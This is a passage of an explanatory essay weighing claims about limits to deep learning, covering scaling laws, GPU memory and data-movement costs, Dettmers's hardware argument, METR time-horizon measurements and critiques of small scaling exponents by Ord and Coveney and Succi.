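# Physical and computational limits to deep learning, and how much weight expert claims about them deserve

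## What is being scaled, and what counts as a limit

Deep learning builds computer programs called neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic, by adjusting numbers called parameters until the program's output fits a large body of examples. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Since the early 2010s, deep learning has become the dominant method in image recognition and machine translation, and it underlies the large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, that now write software and prove theorems. Much of the improvement came from applying the same method with more computation, more data and bigger networks. Experts disagree about whether this approach is close to a fundamental limit or can go much further.

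### What training involves

A deep learning system has four parts, in the description that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. The architecture fixes which arithmetic happens in which order. The task supplies a number, the loss, for how badly the network does on the data. The learning rule then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each parameter a small step that way:

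$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the loss's slope and η for the step size. Training repeats this step a very large number of times.

A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes this stage, called pretraining, as the training of a compressor, because a good predictor of text can also be used to store the text in fewer bits.

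Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute, the total number of operations used in training, was roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Nearly all of those operations are multiplications and additions inside large tables of numbers, and most of them do not depend on one another. They can therefore run in parallel on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally designed for video games that has thousands of small arithmetic units. An ordinary processor has perhaps a few dozen, though they are more flexible. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. Real workloads run slower because the arithmetic units sit idle until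 numbers arrive from memory or from other chips, and moving those numbers also takes energy. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would need about 25 years to train GPT-3. Ten thousand of them would need about a day if utilisation stayed at 40%, which is harder to maintain as more chips have to exchange numbers.

Labs now scale reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a second stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group,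 found that AI progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

Labs also increase inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer. A model can write out pages of reasoning before answering, or make several attempts and keep the best. A lab pays for training compute once and for inference compute with every answer, so a shortage of chips affects the two differently.

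### The form of a scaling law

Labs were willing to spend so much on training because the payoff looked predictable. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as computation, data or model size grows. For computation it usually has this form:

$$\text{error} = \text{floor} + \text{constant} \times \text{compute}^{-\text{exponent}}$$

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. Some of this error remains because text is partly unpredictable. No reader can know, for example, which name a novelist will choose for a character. The floor depends on the text and the scoring method, and researchers can only estimate it by extending the curve.

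The constant sets the height of the curve. A better algorithm or cleaner data lowers the constant, which has the same effect as adding computation. Effective compute includes these improvements, so an algorithm that reaches the same error with a third of the FLOP triples effective compute.

The scaling exponent sets how fast the part of the error above the floor shrinks as computation grows. Multiplying the computation by k multiplies that part by k^−exponent. The fitted exponents for language models are far below one, so each further fall in error requires a multiple of the computation already used.

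In this formula, extra computation never stops helping, though it helps less as the curve flattens towards the floor. The formula is also only a fit to data. Simon and colleagues class scaling laws as simple empirical laws, like Kepler's and Hooke's. Hooke's law describes a spring well until someone stretches it too far, and a scaling law could fail in a similar way outside the range that researchers have measured.

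A small drop in error can also accompany a large gain in ability. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put the log-perplexity (the loss) of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and reported that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The loss of that model was only about 0.15 lower than GPT-4's, though reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which this number doesn't capture, surely contributed to the gain in ability.

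The same data show how hard it is to infer a limit from a trend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models that OpenAI disclosed, all scored on code from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) took the figures as support for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the change to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then catching up. The chart plots loss against date rather than FLOP, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from computation and how much from better methods. On either reading, the slow years did not indicate that the loss was near its floor.

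### Five things that people call a limit

A law of physics is the strictest kind of limit. The Landauer bound, for example, is the least energy that erasing one bit must release as heat at a given temperature. It limits how much computation a machine that erases bits can do per joule. More energy still allows more computation, and the bound doesn't determine how much computation a given ability requires. Running the machine colder lowers the bound, although refrigeration then takes energy. Circuits that avoid erasing bits would not be subject to it, but nobody has yet made them competitive.

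A single chip technology can reach its limits long before computing reaches the limits set by physics. In the mid-2000s, processor clock speeds stopped climbing because faster switching produced more heat than engineers could remove. Manufacturers instead put more processing units on each chip, and computation per chip kept growing. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for shrinking neural networks to run on modest hardware, argues that GPUs are now close to a similar limit. If he is right, price-performance (the computation a dollar of hardware buys) will grow more slowly until a successor appears. Progress would become more expensive but remain possible, since labs could keep buying existing chips.

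Supply constraints are more ordinary limits, such as a lab being unable to get enough electricity, chips, text or money this year. These shortages mostly cause delays and higher prices, and the remedy is to build more, which takes years for a power station or a chip factory. Text is different because the stock of human writing grows slowly however much anyone pays for it. Labs can instead train on the same text several times, use text written by models, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own practice material.

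A theorem can show that a task is impossible, but only for the machine and task it describes. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces each token. Theorists can prove that some problems cannot be solved in a single pass. If the model can write down intermediate results or run a program, the proof no longer covers the system in use. Many other results are conditional lower bounds, which prove that a task needs at least a certain amount of computation, provided some unproved hypothesis is true. A theorem about the worst possible inputs also may not apply to the inputs people actually have.

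Finally, diminishing returns don't rule out further progress, but they mean that each further improvement takes more compute. Whether progress then slows depends on how fast the supply of effective compute grows. Under the scaling formula, if compute multiplies by the same factor every year, the part of the error above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, even though each additional FLOP reduces it by less. Progress slows when something else, such as a power shortage or the end of a chip technology, ends this exponential growth. A claim that deep learning is "hitting a limit" can therefore combine two of these senses, and the forecast depends on both parts being true.

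### What continued acceleration would mean

Anyone who claims that progress is accelerating needs to specify the quantity they are measuring. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, so whether progress looks exponential or stalled depends partly on what someone chose to plot. This is a strong objection to plotting "intelligence", but a much weaker one to plotting things that can be counted.

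Three such quantities are useful here. They are the training compute of the largest runs, the dollar cost of reaching a fixed score on a given benchmark, and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The benchmark cost falls as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Acceleration continues if training compute and time horizon keep growing, and cost keeps falling, by at least their present yearly factors. The three don't have to move together. For example, a shortage of electricity could stall training compute while better algorithms kept lowering the cost of a benchmark score.

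The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. An AI agent then gets six runs at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

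$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon, the length at which the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less than the human time. Nor does a two-hour horizon make every two-hour task a coin toss. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

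Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the news outlet The Information. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold each year, up from less than fourfold from 2019 through 2025, when it doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

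METR needed the longer tasks because its earlier set could no longer distinguish between the best models. In January, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of that set's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and it later marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Cotra gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, for which the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

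The level of METR's time horizon is less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have had stronger people on the harder tasks, an untested bias that would affect the growth rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so this unevenness should matter less for recent models.

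A bigger doubt is which kinds of work the number covers. METR (2026) itself points out that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed in those tasks useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% reliability, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. He inferred the extrapolated horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. He also observes that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the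 extrapolations imply, which is more serious because it concerns the growth rate. The 3.6-month doubling is therefore good evidence about well-specified technical tasks but weaker evidence about other work.

There are four positions on whether such growth can last. The first is that GPUs have nearly exhausted the improvements that physics permits, so computation will soon stop getting cheaper. The second is that the exponents are so small that further scale, even where labs can achieve it, improves models too little to justify the expense. The third, held by some theorists, is that theorems show these models cannot do certain tasks, however large they grow. The fourth opposes the other three and holds that chips, algorithms and new kinds of training could still multiply effective compute many times over before any of these limits binds.

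## The case that chips are close to their physical limits

Tim Dettmers set out the hardware argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay from December 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and specialises in quantization, which means storing a network's numbers in fewer bits. He complains that AI forecasters treat computation as an abstract quantity, when it consists of moving and combining physical signals. He defended the essay in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026) against the computer scientist Dan Fu. Fu thinks labs greatly underuse the chips they already have, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025).

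### Why moving numbers costs more than computing with them

Dettmers starts from the premise that useful computation has to combine numbers stored close together and bring in numbers from further away. Smaller transistors keep making the combining more efficient, but they help much less with moving the numbers, because the signals still have to cross the chip.

His evidence is the cache, a small memory on the chip that holds numbers the processor will soon need. On a GPU, each group of arithmetic units has its own level-1 (L1) cache, and all groups share a larger level-2 (L2) cache. Both use the same kind of circuit, but the L2 cache is further away and slower. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) gives L1 sizes of about 128 or 256 kilobytes and L2 sizes of about 30 or 60 megabytes on two recent chips. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through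 Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that a read from L1 took about 32 ticks of the chip's clock. A read from L2 took about 6.5 times as long as one from L1, and a read from main memory took about twice as long as one from L2.

Those levels differ in more than distance, so a measurement within a single cache is cleaner evidence. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed reads of one L2 cache from all 142 groups of arithmetic units on the chip. Reads took 222 to 339 clock ticks, depending on where the request started and which part of the cache held the number. On a newer, larger chip with an L2 cache of the same nominal size, reads took 120 to 174 nanoseconds, compared with 89 to 136 on the L40, which is consistent with the longer paths on a bigger chip.

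Dettmers says that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance, which is too strong as a general rule. The delay of a bare wire does grow this way, but designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length. Cache delays also grow more slowly than the rule suggests, since L2 holds a couple of hundred times as much as L1 and takes 6.5 times as long to access. A safer claim is that on a flat chip, a memory with four times the area extends about twice as far.

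Moving data farther also takes more energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives a figure of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from main memory, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. These figures describe chips from well over a decade ago. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips beside a modern GPU, needs far less energy. The bandwidth and power that *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists for the latest generation imply about 200 picojoules for the same 64 bits. But arithmetic now takes less energy too, so a large gap remains.

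The gap between how fast chips do arithmetic and how fast data reaches them has widened for decades. According to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), peak arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold in 20 years. Over the same period, the bandwidth of main memory (bytes delivered per second) rose 100-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips rose 30-fold. That works out at about 73% a year for arithmetic, 26% for memory and 19% for links.

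### When extra arithmetic is wasted

Dettmers concludes that designers could put much more arithmetic on a chip but couldn't supply it with numbers. Engineers express this with the roofline model, which Patel and Singh use throughout their survey:

$$\text{speed} \leq \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it fetches. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so a program must perform about 300 operations per byte to reach the chip's peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

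Generating text for a single user uses only a small fraction of a chip's arithmetic speed. To produce one token from a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, the chip has to read all 16 gigabytes of them, which takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two operations per parameter, takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would not produce the token any sooner.

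Companies get around this by answering many users at once, so that each parameter they fetch serves all of them. This doesn't help with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, because each user has a separate one. Patel and Singh calculate that for one 8-billion-parameter model, the cache reaches 17 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, slightly more than the parameters take up. Bandwidth therefore still limits how fast a model can work through long documents and long written reasoning, however many users share the chip.

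The essay does not discuss how training differs. In training, as in reading a prompt, the chip processes many tokens together, so it multiplies large tables of numbers and can reuse each number it fetches. Suppose it keeps an s × s block of the result in its own memory. Each step then fetches 2s numbers and performs 2s² operations, or s operations per number. At two bytes per number, the H100 needs s to be about 600 to keep its arithmetic units busy, and a block of that size fits on the chip. Extra arithmetic capacity is therefore useful for this work, provided the chip has enough memory of its own.

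That memory has to grow quickly, however, because the block takes up s² places. If arithmetic speed rises fourfold and bandwidth stays the same, s must also rise fourfold and the on-chip memory sixteenfold. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. By the same reasoning, keeping the arithmetic units busy would have taken about 22 times as much on-chip memory. This is a good reason to believe Dettmers's claim that memory now takes up most of a chip's area, although he gives no figures. He exaggerates when he says that a chip with 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, though useless, would be easy to build, because it would give off a megawatt of heat even at a tenth of a picojoule per operation.

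### Gains that engineers can make only once

According to Dettmers, manufacturers made each new GPU look much better, even though the basic technology had stopped improving, by adding features that each give a one-time gain. He lists 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a unit for copying blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one instruction, which spreads the overhead of an instruction over many operations. HBM gets its bandwidth from a very wide connection, originally 1,024 wires per stack. The copying unit moves data while the arithmetic units keep working.

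Number formats are the clearest example of why such gains run out. Storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the data to be moved and shrinks the multiplying circuits, and going to 8 bits and then 4 repeats the gain. But four bits can represent only 16 values, and only two more halvings are possible, to two bits and then one. To make so few values usable, engineers divide the parameters into blocks and store a scaling factor for each block. With 64 parameters to a block and a 16-bit factor, this adds a quarter of a bit per parameter.

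Dettmers bases his claim that number formats have reached their limit on his own earlier experiments. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports more than 35,000 experiments on how best to use a fixed number of bits, such as for 30 billion parameters at 8 bits each or 60 billion at 4. The models tested had 19 million to 176 billion parameters. For a given total number of bits, accuracy improved as precision fell from 16 bits to 4, and got worse at 3. The largest models in two of the model families dropped almost to chance at 3 bits.

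The result is solid for the methods they tested, but it does not establish a limit on hardware. They shortened the stored parameters of already trained models and left the inputs at 16 bits, so they did not test arithmetic in which every number is short. They also wrote that other methods might work below 4 bits. Dettmers's own group has since gone lower. In *dlab Open Source Week*, Dettmers (2026) describes running a 35-billion-parameter model at 1.5 bits per parameter, with "high-quality output" at 450 tokens per second, but gives no accuracy scores. If the quality holds up, 4 bits was not the floor for storage, and going to 1.5 makes a model about 2.7 times smaller. That would still leave little to gain from further steps of the same kind, so Dettmers was probably right that the gains run out but set the limit at too many bits.

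*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares Nvidia's B200 with its predecessor, the H200, and the results fit his account of where the improvements come from. The B200 joins two large pieces of silicon where the H200 has one, and adds 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic. It trained a small language model 1.55 times as fast as the H200 and an image model 1.85 times as fast, so in these tests twice as many pieces of silicon gave less than twice the speed. Energy efficiency improved by 32%. However, the language model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the test may not show what the chip can do in a large training run.

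### The transformer and the price of progress

Dettmers extends the argument from chips to the programs that run on them. He says physical computation requires local work and the collection of distant information, and that a transformer does both in about the simplest way possible. It alternates between transforming the numbers for each token separately, which is the local work, and attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens. He thinks better ways of gathering information may still be found, but with diminishing returns. He therefore calls the architecture close to physically optimal.

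This is the weakest step in the essay. Dettmers doesn't say what quantity the transformer optimises, and he offers no lower bound to compare it with. Changes to attention have also greatly reduced data movement. In Patel and Singh's comparison, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters needs 2.1 gigabytes of key-value cache for 4,096 tokens. A model ten times larger from the same family needs only 1.3 gigabytes, because groups of its attention units share stored results. A later method cut the cache to about a tenth of the original design's size at similar or better quality. All of these models are transformers, so if the general design is now near its optimum, it got there only after improvements of this size, and Dettmers doesn't show that they were the last.

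He also proposes a general rule that linear progress needs exponential resources. One reason is that resources take up space, and the more of them a project gathers in one place, the more they interfere with each other. The other is that most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones and overlap with them, so they add less than independent ideas can. He points to particle physics, where experiments cost billions and have mostly ruled theories out. The rule is roughly accurate for scaling laws, but only a handful of examples support extending it to all research, and whether it holds there depends on how one measures a unit of progress.

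The rule matters for Dettmers's forecast because he thinks improvements in hardware used to offset it. Suppose each step of progress takes four times as much computation as the one before. If a dollar also buys four times as much computation by each new step, every step costs the same. If it buys only twice as much, the fifth step after the first costs 32 times as much as the first. If hardware doesn't improve, that step costs 1,024 times as much. He says AI has moved from roughly the first case to the third.

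The first case doesn't describe the recent past well. Patel and Singh list an unconfirmed estimate that GPT-4, from 2023, took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly 32 times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. If peak chip speed grew at its long-run rate of 73% a year, faster chips would account for about a fivefold rise, and more chips, longer runs and better utilisation would account for the other factor of six. Labs were already paying much more for each increase in compute. The end of hardware gains would make further increases even more expensive, but it would remove only one source of growth.

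### The claims that carry dates

The essay contains several forecasts specific enough to check.

| Dettmers's claim in December 2025 | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| GPU price-performance peaked around 2018, and later gains came from one-off features | The cost of computation in one fixed number format kept falling quickly after 2018 |
| The last generation of significant GPU improvements has already arrived | Later chips do much more real work per dollar |
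| Improvements at the level of the rack run out in 2026 or 2027 | Better racks keep making answers much cheaper after 2027 |
| Scaling has one year left, perhaps two | Larger training runs keep producing clear gains after 2027 |

A rack is a cabinet of GPUs with fast links between them. Dettmers expects the remaining gains from rack design to come largely from moving key-value caches more efficiently. He thinks there is essentially one best design and that engineers will soon reach it.

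Dettmers agrees that GPUs kept getting faster after 2018, so by a peak in that year he must mean that price-performance stopped rising once the one-off features are set aside. His chronology doesn't quite work, because at least one feature on his list, HBM, came before 2018. Slides from Stanford CS149 (2025), a university computing course, date the first GPU with HBM to 2015 and Nvidia's first to 2016.

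The scaling claim is a different kind of forecast because it depends on budgets and power supplies, and the physics of data movement doesn't determine when those will limit scaling. Dettmers also thought that Google's Gemini model might signal a plateau in late 2025. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 is evidence against that interpretation.

### What follows from the physics alone

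If the argument about data movement is right, we should expect improvements in arithmetic alone to bring smaller gains, especially in generating text, and shorter number formats to stop helping soon. Ma and Patterson, who work on chips at Google, agree that memory is the problem. They report that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became 35% more expensive per gigabyte from 2023 to 2025. Memory chips also now take more than ten years to quadruple in density, up from three to six.

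They still list ways to improve hardware, including stacks of flash memory with ten times the capacity of HBM, and processors placed directly beneath or beside memory, which could deliver two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Stacking matters for Dettmers's argument because building upwards shortens distances in a way that the geometry of a flat chip doesn't account for. It also creates problems, above all in removing heat. Dettmers allows for better HBM and packaging but treats them as small exceptions. If memory is what limits chips, though, these improvements would help most.

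The conclusion in the essay's title depends not only on physics but also on a definition of AGI and several economic claims, which could be right or wrong whatever happens to chips. Dettmers counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, so software that could do every desk job would not qualify. He then argues that robots will have little effect because data from the physical world costs too much to collect, factories already have specialised machines, and a household robot saves too little time to be worth having.

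The energy limit on human brains is weak evidence that chips are close to their own limit. Dettmers argues that brains stopped growing because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for both her own brain and her baby's if they were larger, and that digital computers are nearing the same kind of limit. Energy does limit both, but at very different levels. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can draw hundreds of millions.

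He also calls superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, a fantasy, because a system that improved itself would still need exponentially growing resources. The physical argument supports part of this, since even a very capable AI would have to wait for factories to build and test new memory. But diminishing returns don't show that progress will end before machines overtake people, and his argument that software has little room left to improve depends on the claim about the transformer.

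The essay also makes separate claims about economics. Dettmers thinks that the United States puts too much faith in having the best model, and that China is wiser to spread useful AI through its economy. He also warns that better software and freely available models could make the large labs' data centres less valuable. This warning fits poorly with a forecast of stagnation, because it assumes that people will get more out of the hardware they have. Dettmers reports, for example, that his own group's software can run a 125-billion-parameter model on a single desktop GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

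## The case that more scale buys too little

Language models have small scaling exponents, so each large fall in error takes an enormous multiple of the computation used before. This is related to Dettmers's rule that linear progress needs exponential resources, but it is more exact and doesn't depend on chips. Cheaper hardware would only delay the problem.

### What a small exponent costs

The most quoted exponents come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper in which OpenAI researchers fitted the loss to a power of one resource at a time. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, give them as 0.095 for data, 0.075 for parameters and 0.05 for computation. If the loss follows a power law all the way down to zero, cutting it from L₁ to L₂ multiplies the required resource by

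$$\left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where α is the exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation. With 0.1 it takes 1,024 times.

| Exponent | Compute to halve the error | Compute to cut it tenfold | Years to halve it if effective compute grows twelvefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times | 10²⁰ times | 5.6 |
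| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10¹⁰ times | 2.8 |
| 1/6 | 64 times | 10⁶ times | 1.7 |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 100 times | 0.6 |

The twelvefold growth rate comes from Epoch AI estimates cited in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Training compute rose about fourfold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year.

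Ord calls the returns to scale shockingly poor. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the computation required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely see powers above three in problems they consider tractable. Ord argues that better algorithms lower the constant in the formula but don't change the exponent. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that labs had already halved the error once by using a million times the compute. He said a second halving would take another factor of a million, and that "probably it's game over" at the third.

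Ord doesn't think the labs were foolish to scale. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computation as its predecessor, and each was noticeably better. Training runs in 2020 were so small that a large company could afford to make them thousands of times larger, and a system able to replace half of human labour would repay almost any investment. Ord is criticising progress per dollar; progress per year has been impressive. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, twelvefold annual growth in effective compute lowers the loss by about 12% a year while it lasts.

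### How much error is left to remove

The factor of a million depends on the assumption that the loss can fall to zero. OpenAI's 2020 formula had no floor, but DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study included one and found that the loss above it, called the reducible error, falls with an exponent of about a third in parameters and in data. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so if a lab increases both equally, the exponent for computation is half that, or about a sixth. Halving the reducible error then takes about 64 times the compute.

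The two sets of exponents are compatible. On a curve with a floor, the exponent that a researcher measures for the total loss is

$$\alpha_{\text{measured}} = \alpha \times \frac{L - L_0}{L}$$

where L₀ is the floor. If 30% of the loss lies above the floor, a true exponent of a sixth looks like 0.05 and a true exponent of a third looks like 0.1, close to what OpenAI found.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) address this objection in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* and maintain that scaling is still unsustainable. They calculate that a floor of only 1% of the starting loss dominates the curve once the size of the data or model passes about a million, so large models operate where the measured exponent is low. The calculation is right, but it doesn't support their conclusion. The measured exponent shrinks near a floor because most of the remaining loss comes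 from the unpredictability of text, which no method could remove. The model can keep learning the predictable part at the old rate. Ord makes a similar mistake when he treats the bend in Chinchilla's curve as evidence that returns are worse than a power law, since a floor would produce the same bend.

Succi and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect small exponents, which they take from Sharma and Kaplan, who model a network as approximating a smooth function by dividing a space into N small cells. In d dimensions, the width of a cell shrinks as N^(−1/d). A straight-line approximation inside each cell has an error proportional to the width squared, and the loss squares that error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). The relevant d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. For language models, Succi and colleagues put it at around 100, which gives an exponent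 of 0.04. The exponent would be smaller for rough data, such as a turbulent fluid, where velocity changes abruptly over short distances and the exponent would drop to about a third of that.

From this they conclude that any data with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. However, they introduce 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, so the actual exponent could be above 0.1. The model is a plausible account of why learning high-dimensional data takes so many resources, but it doesn't prove that it takes too many.

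### From predicting text to doing science

Coveney and Succi's 2025 paper makes the strongest claim in this debate, that raising language models to the reliability of scientific work is "intractable by any reasonable measure". Coveney and Succi both come from computer simulation, where people know how fast an error falls as computation increases. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which averages random samples, the error falls with the square root of the number of samples, an exponent of 0.5, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many samples. Scientists already consider that demanding. With an exponent of 0.1, the same cut takes ten billion times the resources, and with 0.05 it takes 10²⁰ times the computation. Starting from GPT-3, that would be a training run of 3 × 10⁴³ FLOP, which would take ten million H100s about 10¹⁴ years at peak speed.

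They cite GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model from early 2025, as an example of small exponents in practice. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as its predecessor, GPT-4o. It wrote better and seemed more empathetic, but they saw no substantial gain in mathematics or science.

The argument depends mainly on treating the loss like the error of a simulation. Coveney and Succi admit that this is "not entirely correct". A wrong guess about the next word often does no harm, and pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. They argue that the difference between loss and simulation error would disappear if models had to do quantitative work, but they don't demonstrate this, and there is reason to doubt it.

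The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are routine. Suppose a solution is 1,000 tokens long and ten of them decide whether the answer is right. If the model's chance of choosing correctly at each of those ten rises from 50% to 95%, the average loss falls by only 0.006, but the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 60%. A small fall in loss can therefore accompany a large gain in tasks completed.

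The losses of OpenAI's own models are consistent with this. Loss fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, which corresponds to about 37 times the computation even with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. This conversion is rough, because the exponent comes from different text and the later model also had reinforcement learning. Still, little follows from the amount of computation needed to halve the loss, since a much smaller reduction came with a change that mathematicians cared about. This answers only the claim that there is a wall, though, because the next fall of 0.15 may not matter as much as the last.

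Coveney and Succi also assume that accuracy has to come from a better single prediction, but it can come from making repeated attempts and checking each one. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in ten and a program can recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, 22 of them cut the chance of having no correct answer to about a tenth, and 44 cut it to about a hundredth. Each further tenfold reduction takes another 22 attempts, whereas under the scaling law it would take ten billion times the resources. This method needs a reliable checker and some chance of success on each attempt, conditions that are often met in mathematics and programming but not in much of experimental science.

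Their analysis leaves out models that reason at length before answering, and they doubt that agents built from language models will scale sustainably. Yet they commend AlphaEvolve, which uses the arrangement that reduces errors quickly: a language model proposes changes to programs, and a separate process selects the ones that work.

The paper also offers a cause for the small exponents. Networks turn simple, bell-shaped inputs into outputs with more extreme values, which take many samples to estimate accurately, so the uncertainty shrinks slowly. Large data sets also contain many accidental correlations. Both effects are real in statistics, but this explanation is a hypothesis, because the paper derives no exponent from either effect and concedes that the functions in modern networks suppress some of the extremes. The paper makes a good case that nobody will reach scientific precision by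 lowering the pretraining loss alone, but its argument about systems that check their work is weak.

### A projection for 2025

This argument was made about other systems before it was made about language models. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 research papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text. They recorded each model's error and how much computation it used, then fitted curves to the results.

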